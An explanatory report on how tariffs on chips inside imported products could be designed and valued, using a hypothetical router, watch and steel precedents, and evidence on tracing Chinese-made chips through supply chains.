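# Component tariffs on semiconductors and AI hardware, and how they work alongside export controls

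## Tariffs, chips and the other tools of technology policy

A tariff, or import duty, is a tax on imported goods. Most tariffs depend on what the finished product is and which country made it. A component tariff depends instead on a part inside the product, so an importer would owe duty on a router assembled in Vietnam if it contained a Chinese chip. The United States put a tariff on certain advanced AI chips in January 2026, and several policy analysts want a component tariff on Chinese chips. Both are part of a wider contest with China over semiconductors, the silicon chips that process and store data in electronic devices. The United States also restricts what American companies may sell to China and where Americans may invest.

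### Who pays a duty, and how customs sets it

The importer pays the tariff. If an American cloud company buys servers from a manufacturer in Taiwan and imports them itself, it owes the duty to U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that collects tariffs at the border. The seller may absorb some of the cost by cutting its price to keep the order, or the buyer may pass some on by raising its own prices. USAFacts' *What are tariffs and how do they work?* cites the Bureau of Labor Statistics as saying that consumers in the importing country often bear the cost.

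To calculate the tariff owed, an importer first classifies the product by finding its line in the Harmonized Tariff Schedule, which lists goods and their tariff rates. Integrated circuits and computers have separate lines. Most rates are ad valorem, a percentage of the customs value. The U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties* defines the usual customs value as the price paid or payable for the goods when sold for export to the United States, plus certain extras such as packing costs and selling commissions. For a server, this is based on the price of the whole machine, and the ordinary calculation doesn't require anyone to state what the chips inside it cost.

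The importer must also declare a country of origin, because some tariffs apply only to goods from particular countries. If a product was made in several countries, officials generally assign it to the one where it last underwent a "substantial transformation", meaning work that turned it into an article with a new name, character or use. U.S. Customs and Border Protection uses this test to decide whether a good counts as Chinese under Section 301, the trade law behind most of the special tariffs on China.

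The test is hard to apply to chips, because one country often makes the silicon and another puts it in its protective package. In *The country of origin of an integrated circuit* (2025), U.S. Customs and Border Protection considered a chip that Analog Devices, an American company, had fabricated in Taiwan and packaged in the Philippines. The agency decided that packaging had not changed the chip's identity or intended use, so for labelling purposes it came from Taiwan. In an older ruling, U.S. Customs decided that assembling and encapsulating the silicon did transform it, so the origin was the country where that happened. Each ruling depends on its own facts, but the uncertainty about origin also affects any chip tariff aimed at one country.

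Importers classify their own goods and declare the value, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Tariff Policy* (2018) explains, and CBP reviews the paperwork, audits occasionally and collects the money. It does not inspect every shipment. Congress made importers legally responsible for these declarations in a 1993 customs reform, according to the U.S. Customs Service's *Importing into the United States* (2002). They must take "reasonable care" to get classification, value and origin right, and must keep records that CBP can inspect, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Customs 101* explains. Under a component tariff, importers would therefore have to provide facts about the insides of their products that many have never had to collect.

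### Why a tariff on chips misses most chips

Customs classifies an imported phone as a single product. Its chips, screen and battery are not listed separately on the import form, so a tariff on the customs category for integrated circuits does not apply to the chips inside the phone.

In *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?*, a paper for the American Enterprise Institute, Miller (2025) tried to estimate the value of chips that enter the United States inside other goods and so are missing from recorded chip imports. Worldwide chip sales came to $627 billion in 2024. Miller assumed that the United States uses about a quarter of those chips, or $156 billion, because it accounts for about a quarter of the world economy. American factories produce roughly $68 billion by his figures, and recorded imports add only $40 billion. The remaining $50 billion or so must have come in as parts of other goods.

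This rough estimate assumes that chip use tracks GDP, and it leaves out American chip exports, which were $44 billion in 2023 according to Miller's own trade data. Subtracting those exports from the domestic supply would push the hidden amount towards $90 billion, which would strengthen his point.

The $40 billion in chip imports that customs does record includes notable amounts from Malaysia, the Philippines and Costa Rica, which package chips but fabricate few or none. Intel and Texas Instruments make much of their silicon in the United States, send it to plants in those countries for packaging, and bring it back. A plain tariff on imported chips would therefore tax companies that already do the most valuable part of the work at home, while adding no charge for a foreign chip inside a foreign dishwasher. Miller concludes that the United States should tariff the chips inside devices, but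 only Chinese ones, because most other chipmaking countries put up no comparable trade barriers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Winning the Next Phase of the Chip War* likewise argues that trade measures against Chinese chips have to cover those inside other products.

### An AI server's journey to an American data centre

Some AI servers are built around Nvidia's H200, an AI accelerator, which is a processor designed to do the enormous numbers of parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia designs the chip in California but owns no chip factories, so TSMC in Taiwan, the largest contract chipmaker, makes it. TSMC starts with a blank disc of silicon called a wafer, and machines build up the circuits on it layer by layer over several months. Lithography tools project the pattern for each layer onto the wafer with light, etching tools carve it out, and other tools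 deposit new material. These tools are called chipmaking equipment, and they are a separate trade from chips. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines.

The finished wafer holds dozens of processors, which workers cut apart for packaging. Packaging an ordinary chip takes little more than a plastic case and some electrical connections. An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because it can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. HBM consists of stacked memory chips that sit right beside the processor, joined to it by thousands of short connections. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. An H200 carries six stacks, so the package may contain South Korean memory before the accelerator leaves Taiwan.

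The accelerators are then built into servers. A common design puts eight H200s on one board and adds general-purpose processors, more memory, networking cards, power supplies and cooling. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble these servers in several countries, including Taiwan and Mexico. If the assembly happens in Mexico, no US duty is due when the accelerators are shipped there from Taiwan, because they haven't entered the United States. When the finished server reaches Texas, the importer declares it as a computer. If CBP accepts that assembly produced a new article, the server's country of origin is Mexico, and the entry lists neither the Taiwanese processor nor the Korean memory.

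The same machine also contains many cheap chips that regulate voltage, control fans and read temperatures. These are called foundational, legacy or mature-node chips, and they are made with older manufacturing processes. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration announces new tariffs on Chinese chips and electronic components* puts the legacy range at 22 nanometres and above. Cars, medical devices and washing machines depend almost entirely on these chips. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, which covers competition with the Chinese Communist Party, write in an assessment that most foundational chips still come from the United States and close partners. They add that most of the new factories China is building will also make them, and that a single military system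 can contain thousands.

Much confusion in the tariff debate comes from treating these products as one category. China is a large and growing producer of foundational chips. It has mainly bought its accelerators and HBM from others, though it is trying to make its own, and it still relies on foreign suppliers for the most advanced chipmaking equipment. A US tariff on Chinese chips falls mostly on foundational chips, which nobody uses to train AI models.

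### What a chip tariff might be for

The most familiar aim of a chip tariff is domestic production. A duty makes foreign chips more expensive, which may persuade a company to build a factory in Arizona instead. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips*, a fact sheet on the January 2026 tariff, puts this aim first, along with reducing reliance on foreign suppliers in general, and does not mention China.

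Reducing dependence on China is a narrower goal, and a new factory in Japan or Malaysia would serve it as well as one in Arizona. Phillips-Robins, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, argues for it in *Filling the Foundational Chip Gap*. He fears that China will come to dominate foundational chips and could then cut off supply in a crisis. He would start with measures against products that contain Chinese chips.

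Tariffs also raise revenue. They brought in $32 billion in 2016, about 1% of federal revenue by the Congressional Research Service's count, but the second Trump administration has relied on them much more heavily. Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* reports that the tariffs proposed in November 2026 were meant partly to replace revenue lost in court. Tariffs give negotiators something to trade away as well. The January 2026 proclamation directed officials to negotiate chip agreements with other countries. News India Times (2026) reports that in November the US Trade Representative wrote that tariffs on China should be closer to 40% if not for the talks under way. The remark was intended to push Beijing to keep its promises.

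The last possible aim is to slow a rival. If Chinese chipmakers lost their American customers, including those who buy Chinese chips inside finished goods, they would have less to spend on research and new plants. The effect depends on how much they earn from those customers now and whether that money has any bearing on AI chips.

These aims conflict. A tariff that succeeds in moving production home stops raising revenue. A company deciding whether to build a factory that will take years to pay off wants to know the duty will last, whereas a negotiator wants to be able to drop it at short notice. The research firm Rhodium Group's *Trump Has a Bold Vision for Artificial Intelligence. Tariffs Could Wreck It* points out that broad semiconductor tariffs, extending to products that contain chips, are also hard to reconcile with the president's hopes for AI investment in the United States. Whether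 a chip tariff works therefore depends on which aim it is meant to serve.

### Export controls and outbound investment restrictions

An export control bars companies from sending certain goods or technology abroad, or requires them to get a licence first. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the American controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Some of these controls also cover goods that foreign factories make with American technology, so Washington can restrict the sale of a Taiwanese-made accelerator to China.

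An outbound investment restriction bars investors from putting money into certain foreign companies, or requires them to notify the government when they do. US Treasury rules in force since January 2025 cover Chinese firms working on semiconductors, quantum technology and AI.

An export control meant to keep accelerators out of Chinese data centres restricts the sale itself. An American tariff does not apply to a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Shanghai. It can affect China's AI industry only indirectly, through its effect on Chinese companies' earnings, unless the government first requires the chips to pass through the United States.

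### The president's tariff powers

The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax imports, and a president can use that power only where Congress has delegated it by statute. Two statutes matter most for chips.

The Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962* (2025) describes how the government acts on imports that threaten national security under that law. The Commerce Department investigates a type of product, consulting the Defense Department, and must report within 270 days. If it finds a threat, the president has 90 days to decide whether he agrees and what to do, then 15 days to carry out any action. The law does not define national security, but it requires officials to weigh the economic health of domestic industry as well as military needs. Presidents used it sparingly until the steel and aluminium tariffs of 2018. From 1962 to 1995, the government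 opened 24 investigations or related actions and found a threat in eight cases, seven of them about petroleum.

Section 232 tariffs can also cover goods made from a tariffed material, which officials call derivative products. In August 2025 President Trump extended the metal tariffs to the steel and aluminium content of goods such as motorcycles and lawn mowers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps*, he removed hundreds of products with less than 15% metal content from the tariffs in April 2026 and began charging 25% on the full value of goods made substantially from the metals. The tariff on metal content, which lasted about eight months in its original form, is the nearest thing the United States has to a working precedent for a tariff on chip content.

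Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the administration impose duties in response to a foreign government's unreasonable or discriminatory practices. The US Trade Representative must first investigate the practices, consult that government and publish findings. The duties lapse after four years unless the US government renews them. Because Section 301 can single out one country, it suits a tariff on Chinese chips, and the Federation of American Scientists calls it the most powerful tool available for that purpose. Section 232 is suited to tariffs on a type of product, regardless of which country it comes from.

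In 2025 President Trump imposed his broadest tariffs under a third law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president "regulate" imports during a declared emergency. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), decided on 20 February, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that this word does not include the power to tax. The majority contrasted the emergency law with Section 232, which explicitly mentions duties. The ruling did not address tariffs under Sections 232 and 301, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). The January tariff on AI accelerators rests on Section 232 and therefore survived.

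The administration then sought other legal grounds for its general tariffs. It first used Section 122 of the 1974 act, which caps duties at 15% and lasts only 150 days, and when those duties expired it turned to Section 301. On 25 November 2026 it proposed Section 301 duties on China, the European Union and 12 other economies over excess manufacturing capacity. The Chinese rate would be 20%, added for some goods to an existing 25%. Marketplace reports proposed exemptions for semiconductors and other high-tech goods from Taiwan and South Korea, which supply most of that H200 server's expensive parts. In early December 2026 the duties were still a proposal, with a hearing due on 25 January 2027 and collection unlikely before February or March.

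## How a component tariff is calculated

A component tariff needs a rule for calculating the duty on a part inside an imported product. Phillips-Robins suggests charging either a percentage of the cost of the Chinese chips in the product or a flat amount per chip. A government could also tax the whole product if it contains even one Chinese chip. The duty on the same router could be $6 under one rule and $100 under another.

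### Three designs and one router

A hypothetical router has a customs value of $400 and contains twelve Chinese chips that cost the manufacturer $0.50 each, or $6 in total. The example excludes other duties.

A duty on chip value is t × V, where t is the tariff rate and V is the total value of the Chinese chips. At a rate of 100%, the duty on the router is $6. A per-chip duty is s × n, where s is a fixed sum and n is the number of Chinese chips. At $1 per chip, the duty on the router is $12. A whole-product duty applies only if the product contains at least one Chinese chip. It is r × P, where r is the tariff rate and P is the customs value of the product. At 25%, the duty on the router is $100.

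| Design | Formula | Duty with twelve Chinese chips | Duty with one Chinese chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of chip value | t × V | $6 | $0.50 |
| $1 per chip | s × n | $12 | $1 |
| 25% of the whole product | r × P, if n ≥ 1 | $100 | $100 |

A duty on chip value lets the manufacturer decide whether to replace each chip individually. Replacing one chip saves $0.50 in duty, so the choice depends on how much more the alternative costs. The weakness is that declaring a lower chip price reduces the duty. A Chinese supplier that sells the router maker both chips and power adapters could take ten cents off each chip and add it to the price of the adapters.

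To charge a per-chip duty, customs needs to know the number of chips and the origin of each, but not their prices. A $1 duty would be twenty times the price of a five-cent voltage regulator but only 5% of the price of a $20 processor, so manufacturers would probably replace the cheapest chips first and might keep the processor. They would have a reason to combine several functions in one chip, because the duty on one large chip would be a twelfth of the duty on twelve small ones. The law would also have to define a chip, since an H200 with its stacked memory could count as one chip or as dozens.

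The whole-product duty applies in full if even one of the chips is Chinese. A manufacturer that replaces eleven of the twelve chips still owes $100. If it can't find a substitute for the last one, it may as well keep the other eleven Chinese chips, because they are cheaper. If it can replace all twelve, it saves $100 per router, which would pay for a lot of redesign. The duty also depends on the price of the whole product, so the duty on a $4,000 industrial router with the same twelve chips would be $1,000.

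A manufacturer could cut the whole-product duty without changing any chips by importing the bare circuit board and fitting the case and power supply in the United States. If the board were worth $150, the duty would fall from $100 to $37.50. This might suit a government that wants assembly jobs, but the product would still contain the same Chinese chips.

Lawmakers could soften the all-or-nothing effect by exempting products with very little Chinese chip content. The router's Chinese chips make up 1.5% of its value, so a 2% threshold would exempt it. But a threshold would require someone to value the chips, and avoiding that work is the main advantage of taxing the whole product.

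### The rate that cancels a discount

Suppose the aim is to stop Chinese chipmakers from winning customers on price. The right rate for a duty on chip value then follows from the size of their discount. Let p be the price of an equivalent chip from elsewhere, and let d be the Chinese discount, as a fraction of p. The Chinese chip costs p(1 − d) before duty and p(1 − d)(1 + t) after it. The two chips cost the same when

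p(1 − d)(1 + t) = p

and dividing both sides by p(1 − d) and subtracting 1 gives

t = d/(1 − d).

In Phillips-Robins's example, a 100% tariff offsets a 50% discount. The required rate is always higher than the discount because the duty applies to the discounted price. A 20% discount needs a 25% tariff, and a 75% discount needs a 300% tariff.

Conversely, a tariff of t cancels any discount up to t/(1 + t). The United States already charges a 50% Section 301 duty on Chinese chips imported on their own, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip?*. That duty cancels a discount of up to one third.

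At a 50% discount, the router's twelve chips cost $6, while equivalent chips from elsewhere would cost $12, so switching adds $6 to the cost of parts. Under the 100% duty on chip value, switching also saves $6 in duty, so the manufacturer has no financial reason to prefer either supplier. After the higher cost of parts, switching saves the manufacturer $6 under the $1 charge per chip and $94 under the 25% whole-product duty. A fixed charge of $0.50 per chip would exactly cancel the discount, but only for chips that cost $1 elsewhere, so no single charge would work for both a five-cent part and a $20 one.

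### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats two chips as interchangeable, but a manufacturer usually has to redesign and retest a product before it can change supplier, which is why Phillips-Robins calls supplier relationships "sticky". Suppose that moving the router to non-Chinese chips costs $200,000 in engineering, or $2 each across 100,000 routers. Switching then costs the manufacturer $6 more for chips plus $2 for engineering, so it will stay with its Chinese supplier unless the duty exceeds $8, a rate of 133%.

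The same $2 switching cost helps the tariff if the manufacturer hasn't yet moved to Chinese chips. Moving would save $6 on parts but cost $2 in engineering, so a $4 duty would cancel the gain. That is a rate of 67%, compared with the 133% needed to bring the manufacturer back after it has moved. If k is the switching cost as a fraction of the non-Chinese chips' price, the two rates are (d − k)/(1 − d) and (d + k)/(1 − d). This difference is the best argument for imposing such a tariff early, before Chinese chipmakers have signed up many customers.

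Chinese sellers can also respond by cutting prices further. If the $0.50 chip drops to $0.40, it costs $0.80 after a 100% duty, which again undercuts the $1 alternative. The tariff would have to rise to 150% to bring the cost back to $1. A percentage duty falls with the price, so at 100%, each ten-cent price cut saves the buyer twenty cents. With a fixed charge of $0.50, the same cut would lower the cost only to $0.90. A per-chip duty is therefore more effective against a subsidized seller, though the seller earns less from each chip in either case.

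The break-even rate also depends on how many of the routers enter the United States. If only half do and the manufacturer wants a single design, it pays an extra $6 in parts on every router but saves duty on only half, so the break-even rate doubles to 200%. If volumes justify two designs, the manufacturer could instead make an American version without Chinese chips and keep using those chips elsewhere. A router maker that sells mainly to Americans will respond to a much lower tariff than a phone maker with a worldwide market.

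### Watches

The United States already taxes watches by their parts. Importers have to divide a watch's value among its movement (the mechanism that keeps time), case, strap and battery, and each part has its own rate. *Protest and Application for Further Review of 2704-20-108728* (2025), a CBP ruling on a dispute over watch values, cites a 1933 court decision that movements and cases were already established as separate items before the tariff act of 1913.

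The watch duty combines a fixed sum with percentages. For one common type of battery-powered wristwatch, TariffLens' *9102.11.95.40* (2026) lists a duty of 76 cents per watch, plus a percentage of the value of each of three parts: 8.5% for the case, 2.8% for the strap and 5.3% for the battery. An older CBP ruling concerned a watch worth $2.60, with a movement worth $1.63. At the rates for that model, the duty came to 49 cents, including a fixed sum of 44 cents.

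Because the movement usually carries a flat charge, an importer can save money by claiming that most of a watch's value lies there. At the TariffLens rates, each dollar of value shifted from the case to the movement saves 8.5 cents. The importer in the 2025 dispute had assigned 70% to 75% of each watch's value to the movement. CBP's auditors found an average of about 33% at comparable companies that followed the rules. The importer could not say when or how its percentages were worked out, and it conceded that the method dated from before any current employee joined.

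CBP had recalculated the importer's duties using averages from a database of hundreds of thousands of watch entry lines, sorted by price range, year, country of origin and tariff classification. The importer objected that it couldn't check the comparison and that its solar-powered movements were unlike other companies' products. No such database exists for chips inside routers and dishwashers, so CBP would have to build one from the early declarations, filed by companies still learning how to prepare them.

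The duties on some watches are also a precedent for a tariff on Chinese parts. If a watch has a Chinese band and a Japanese movement, the importer may owe the Section 301 duty only on the band. CBP's *Entry/Entry Summary Reporting for Components of Watches or Clocks* gives the example of a shipment of 1,137 watches worth $154,700.22. The Chinese bands account for $8,789.01 of that, or under 6%, and the importer enters them on a separate line so that the Section 301 duty applies only to them.

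This works because attaching the band to the watch doesn't substantially transform it, so the band remains Chinese in customs law. Chips soldered into a router would need a special rule to the same effect and some way of proving where they came from. A watch also has only four parts to value, and a buyer can see at least two of them. Even so, CBP was still arguing in 2025 over how to divide the price of watches imported in 2018.

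### Steel and aluminium

The metal tariffs came closer to the scale that a chip tariff would need. *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The New Rules* (2026), from the law firm Foley & Lardner, explains that from June 2025, importers of certain products made with steel or aluminium owed duty only on the metal inside. The rate was 50% for most countries. The August expansion covered 407 tariff lines. *Why Section 232 behaves like a supply‑chain regulation* (Fritz, 2025) notes that the expansion was announced on a Friday afternoon and took effect by the following Monday.

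Importers split each entry into two lines, one for the metal and one for everything else. They usually used the purchase invoice as evidence of the metal's value. Fritz lists the alternatives, in order, for cases with no usable invoice: the price of identical or similar metal, a value calculated back from American selling prices, a value calculated from production costs plus normal profit, and a reasonable adaptation of one of these methods. If the value remained unknown, the importer owed duty on the whole product.

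Customs lawyers soon disagreed about whose invoice set the value of the steel. In *Section 232 Valuation In A Gray Area* (Diaz, 2026), a trade lawyer describes two readings of CBP's guidance. Some importers used the price the foreign manufacturer had paid for its steel, while others used the part of their own purchase price attributable to steel, including the cost of shaping it and the manufacturer's profit.

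CBP's base metals specialists took the second view. The *BMCEE Guidance on Section 232 Content Value* (2025) gives the example of a $100 steel window with $20 of glass and other non-steel parts. The specialists subtracted the $20 and counted the remaining $80, including labour, as steel. At a 50% rate, the importer would owe $40. Under the other view, if the window maker had bought the raw steel for $15, the duty would be $7.50.

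In January 2026 the screw importer Express Fasteners sued over this interpretation. The lawyer Eighan (2026) remarks in *Importer Challenges Legality of Section 232 Steel/Aluminum Content "Guidance"* that CBP did not appear to agree with itself. The watch dispute partly supports this. In August 2025 CBP refused to let the watch importer calculate the value of a movement by subtracting the value of the other parts from the total, but by December its metal specialists were recommending subtraction for windows. The watch rules differ because they require a separate value for each part, but in both cases CBP preferred the method that produced more duty.

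President Trump's proclamation of 2 April 2026, *Strengthening Actions Taken to Adjust Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper*, ended the content method. From 6 April, it applied the duties to "the full customs value of the imported product, regardless of metal content". The rates are 50% for goods made almost entirely of metal, 25% for goods made substantially from it and, until the end of 2027, 15% for some equipment.

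In the proclamation, Trump gave general reasons, such as strengthening American metal production and reducing reliance on imports. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens Tariffs on Steel, Aluminum, and Copper Imports* (2026), said more specifically that the duties should reflect full value and not "an artificially low foreign price". ArentFox Schiff's *The President Signs Proclamation Overhauling Section 232 Tariffs* reports that a senior official complained that importers had been declaring too low a value for the metal. Foley & Lardner put more weight on practical problems. Importers often had no access to the steel invoice, and a foreign manufacturer that bought from several mills might not know which steel went into which product.

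These explanations are compatible because the duty depended on the price of an earlier sale that the importer had no part in. Importers who tried to report that price accurately struggled to find it, and dishonest importers could make one up. A chip tariff based on value would have the same problem.

The new method is simpler, but many importers pay more. On a $1,000 machine containing $200 of steel, the old 50% duty on the steel was $100, and the new 25% duty on the whole machine is $250. At these rates, importers pay more whenever metal makes up less than half of the product's value. They still have to measure metal in some cases, because products with less than 15% metal by weight are exempt, but weighing steel is much easier than pricing it. A weight test wouldn't work for chips, because they weigh so little.

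Officials now use a product's tariff classification as a proxy for its metal content. If they taxed chips this way, they might assume that every router contains a certain share of chips and set the router rate accordingly. That would raise money and might encourage production in the United States, but the tariff would be the same on a router with Chinese chips as on one with Japanese chips, so it would give the manufacturer no reason to change supplier.

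The metal rules do keep a discount for products made abroad entirely with American metal, which qualify for a 10% rate. In June 2026 the president extended that rate to capital equipment whose steel or aluminium is at least 85% American by weight, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Updates Tariffs on Steel, Aluminum, and Copper Imports* (2026). A chip tariff could work the same way. If the $400 router owed 25% normally and 10% without Chinese chips, replacing those chips would save the manufacturer $60 per router. An 85% threshold would also give the lower rate to a company that could replace all but one or two parts, though the company would still need records of where each chip came from.

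### Putting a value on a chip inside a product

In the router example, the $400 customs value might consist of $6 for the Chinese chips, $194 for the other parts, and $200 for assembly, overhead and profit. The component tariff depends on how the chips are valued.

Suppose a $400 router contains $200 of parts, including $6 of Chinese chips, and the tariff on the chips is 100%. The duty would be $6 if it were based on what the manufacturer paid for the chips. The chips are 3% of the cost of the parts, so if they were also assigned 3% of the labour and profit, the duty would be $12. Under the method that CBP's metal specialists applied to windows, the $194 of other parts would be subtracted from $400, and the duty would be $206. If the importer didn't know the chips' value and the metal tariff's old default applied, the duty would be $400.

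The $206 figure is absurd, and nobody has proposed it for chips, but it shows why a chip tariff can't simply copy the rules for metals. Subtraction gives a tolerable answer when the taxed material makes up most of the product, as in a steel window, but when the taxed part is tiny, subtraction assigns nearly all of the labour and profit from the rest of the product to that part's value.

The choice also affects the discount formula, which assumes that the duty applies to the chipmaker's price. If CBP valued the chips at $12, the duty under a nominal 100% tariff would be twice their purchase price and would cancel a discount of about 67%, not 50%. An official who uses the formula to set the rate therefore has to define the value as the manufacturer's purchase price, even though the importer may never see the invoice for the chips.

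Sometimes there is no such invoice. A company that makes both chips and appliances may transfer a chip between divisions at an internal price it chooses. Apple designs its own processors and pays TSMC to make them, so TSMC's bill leaves out most of the design work. A Wi-Fi module may combine several chips on one board, and the manufacturer pays a single price for the module. In these cases CBP would have to find a similar chip that is sold commercially, or add up production costs and a normal profit. Many foundational chips are specialised, so a close match may not exist. Steel is easier to value because, as Fritz notes, importers could multiply a published exchange price by the weight.

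Dividing up the shared costs is arbitrary even with good records. In CBP's *Valuation of Imported Watches and Watch Components* (2025), a watch importer asked the agency to approve its formulas. As a fallback, it proposed to assign assembly costs by the time and skill each step took, with 83% going to the movement, 14% to the case and 3% to the strap. For overhead and profit it proposed 60%, 20% and 20%, based on an even split among five purchased parts, three of which belonged to the movement. If it had bought the movement as a single part, the movement's share under the same method would have been a third.

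A published table of standard values would avoid most of this. CBP could value a basic power-management chip at $0.60 and a simple microcontroller at $1.50, whatever the manufacturer paid. Importers would need to know only the type, number and origin of their chips. A standard value also wouldn't fall when a Chinese seller cut its price. In effect, this is a per-chip duty that varies by type, so it treats cheap parts more fairly than a flat $1 would. But CBP would have to keep updating the table because chip prices change quickly, and companies would lobby over every category.

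### The chip-content plan of September 2025

In a September 2025 report carried by BusinessWorld, Reuters said the Trump administration was considering a Commerce Department plan for a duty equal to a percentage of the estimated value of a device's chip content. One source gave a rate of 25%, or 15% for electronics from Japan and the European Union, but stressed that the figures were preliminary. The plan could have covered products from toothbrushes to laptops.

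If the $400 router contained $40 of chips from all sources, the duty would be $10 at the 25% rate and $6 at the 15% rate. According to Reuters, the lower rate depended on where the device came from. So the duty on a router from Japan with Chinese chips could be lower than the duty on one from Vietnam with the same value of Taiwanese chips. The plan was meant to bring manufacturing to the United States, and it would have done little to move buyers away from Chinese chipmakers in particular.

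Officials also discussed a tariff offset, meaning relief for companies that invest in American production. A company would have earned a dollar of exemption for each dollar invested, but only if it moved half its production to the United States. Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, warned that the plan could raise consumer prices when inflation was already above target. He expected American-made goods to become more expensive too, because their manufacturers import parts.

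The plan remained a proposal. In January 2026 the president imposed a much narrower tariff of 25% on certain advanced chips and some products containing them, as described in Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232*. Like a whole-product duty, it can apply to a whole machine, because a listed chip can bring the machine containing it within the tariff. A review that could lead to broader duties was due on 1 July 2026, but *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reported in late August that the government had not published it.

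## Establishing where the chips inside a product were made

In the router example, the importer knew which twelve chips were Chinese. Under a real component tariff, officials would need a rule for what makes a chip Chinese, and importers would need evidence that many of them don't have.

### One chip and four countries

Suppose an American company designs a chip that regulates voltage and sells it under its own brand. A Chinese foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, fabricates the silicon. A plant in Malaysia packages it, and a contract manufacturer in Vietnam solders it into a router for the American market.

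As with the server from Mexico, CBP needs an origin only for the finished product. If it accepts Vietnam as the router's origin, where the chip was made has no effect on the duty. If the American company imported the packaged chip by itself, CBP would have to choose between China and Malaysia. Its 2025 ruling on the Analog Devices chip points to China, and the older ruling on encapsulation points to Malaysia. If a component tariff followed the older ruling, a company could easily avoid it by keeping its Chinese foundry and having the wafers packaged outside China.

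Under a rule based on wafer fabrication, a chip fabricated in China is Chinese wherever it goes next. China applies such a rule to its own chip imports. On 11 April 2025 the China Semiconductor Industry Association, a state-backed trade body, sent its members an urgent notice about declaring origin. The association cited regulations from China's customs administration that define a chip's origin as the place where its four-digit tariff code last changed, according to SMM's *Urgent Notice on Determining Origin of Semiconductor Products* (2025). A blank silicon wafer and a finished circuit have different codes, while bare and packaged circuits share one, so the last change happens at the wafer factory. The association also advised importers to have purchase-order documents ready for customs checks.

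The choice of rule mattered a great deal that week because China had just raised its retaliatory duty on American goods to 125%. Trivium China's *China says 125% tariff will hit US-origin chips* names Texas Instruments and Intel as companies that would owe it because they fabricate chips in the United States. InnovationAus' *US outsourced chipmakers will escape China's tariffs* explains that American designers that outsource fabrication, such as Qualcomm, escaped the duty. Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Chinese foundries were likely to benefit. An American tariff based on fabrication would have the reverse effect on American designers. Qualcomm's chips would owe nothing if TSMC made them in Taiwan, but the voltage regulator would owe duty despite its American brand.

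The Chinese rule covers chips that enter the country as chips, so it doesn't help with finding them inside a router. It also applies regardless of who owns the factory, and TSMC, Samsung and Texas Instruments all make chips in China. If a tariff is meant to take customers away from subsidized Chinese companies, lawmakers may prefer to base it on ownership. Or they could name the companies, as Congress did in a federal procurement ban that starts in December 2027. The result for the voltage regulator depends on which foundry made it. SMIC and Hua Hong are the two Chinese foundries that American chip suppliers use most.

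| Rule | Made by SMIC in China | Made by Hua Hong in China | Made by TSMC in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the whole router | Vietnam | Vietnam | Vietnam |
| Place of wafer fabrication | China | China | China |
| Nationality of the foundry's owner | China | China | Taiwan |
| Procurement ban | Covered | Covered only if officials add Hua Hong | Not covered |

### What companies know about their chips

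The best evidence comes from the *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released in December 2024. BIS had sent out surveys in January 2024 and told the companies it contacted that federal law required them to reply. It received data from 97 companies that put chips into products, in industries such as cars, medical devices and defence. Together they had nearly $3 trillion in annual revenue and used about $111 billion of chips, more than a sixth of world chip sales.

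BIS asked 97 companies whether their products contained chips fabricated in China by Chinese-owned foundries. About 44% of them, or roughly 43 companies, could not tell. Another 38% said that some of their products did, and 17% could say that none did. Smaller importers, with fewer purchasing staff and less influence over suppliers, probably know less.

From the partial information it received, BIS estimated that Chinese foundries made 2.8% of the chips in these companies' products, or 1.3% by value. But products accounting for 66% of sales contained or probably contained at least one such chip. That share rises to 84% when chips from foreign-owned factories in China are included. The average car in the survey had over 1,700 chips, so at the overall rate of 2.8%, about 48 of them would come from Chinese foundries. The estimates depend heavily on three large companies, which accounted for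 80% of the Chinese chip use.

These figures strengthen the case against taxing the whole product. A duty triggered by a single Chinese chip could apply to two-thirds of what these companies sell, even though Chinese foundries supply barely 1% of the value of their chips.

The brand on a chip is little help in telling whether it was made in China. American or European companies designed virtually all the Chinese-made chips in the survey, including the voltage regulator in the router.

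### From the foundry to the customs form

The American designer of the voltage regulator knows which foundry made it, because it placed the order. The importer learns this only if the distributor and the Vietnamese manufacturer pass it on. One company told BIS that such information often doesn't get through because suppliers treat the details of their parts as confidential, its own database has no place to record some of them, and a distributor is often the official buyer. Even for defence products known or expected to contain Chinese chips, companies could name the foundry in only 23% of cases.

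Requiring chip designers to declare the foundry for every part number they sell would establish origin only if each part had one source. American suppliers also used foundries elsewhere for 41% of the chips they sourced from Chinese foundries. Two identical voltage regulators on the same reel could therefore have different origins, so the declaration would have to follow each batch through the distributor's warehouse.

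The importer would next report the number or value of the Chinese chips to CBP. Its incentive to trace them depends on how CBP treats chips of undocumented origin. Suppose the router has 100 chips, 12 of them Chinese, and the duty is $1 per Chinese chip. If CBP treats undocumented chips as Chinese, an importer with no paperwork owes $100, so documenting the other 88 chips saves it $88 per router. If CBP treats them as non-Chinese, the same importer owes nothing and has good reason not to ask its suppliers. The first approach is harsh on an importer whose suppliers refuse to answer, but without it the 44% would have little reason to find out where their chips were made.

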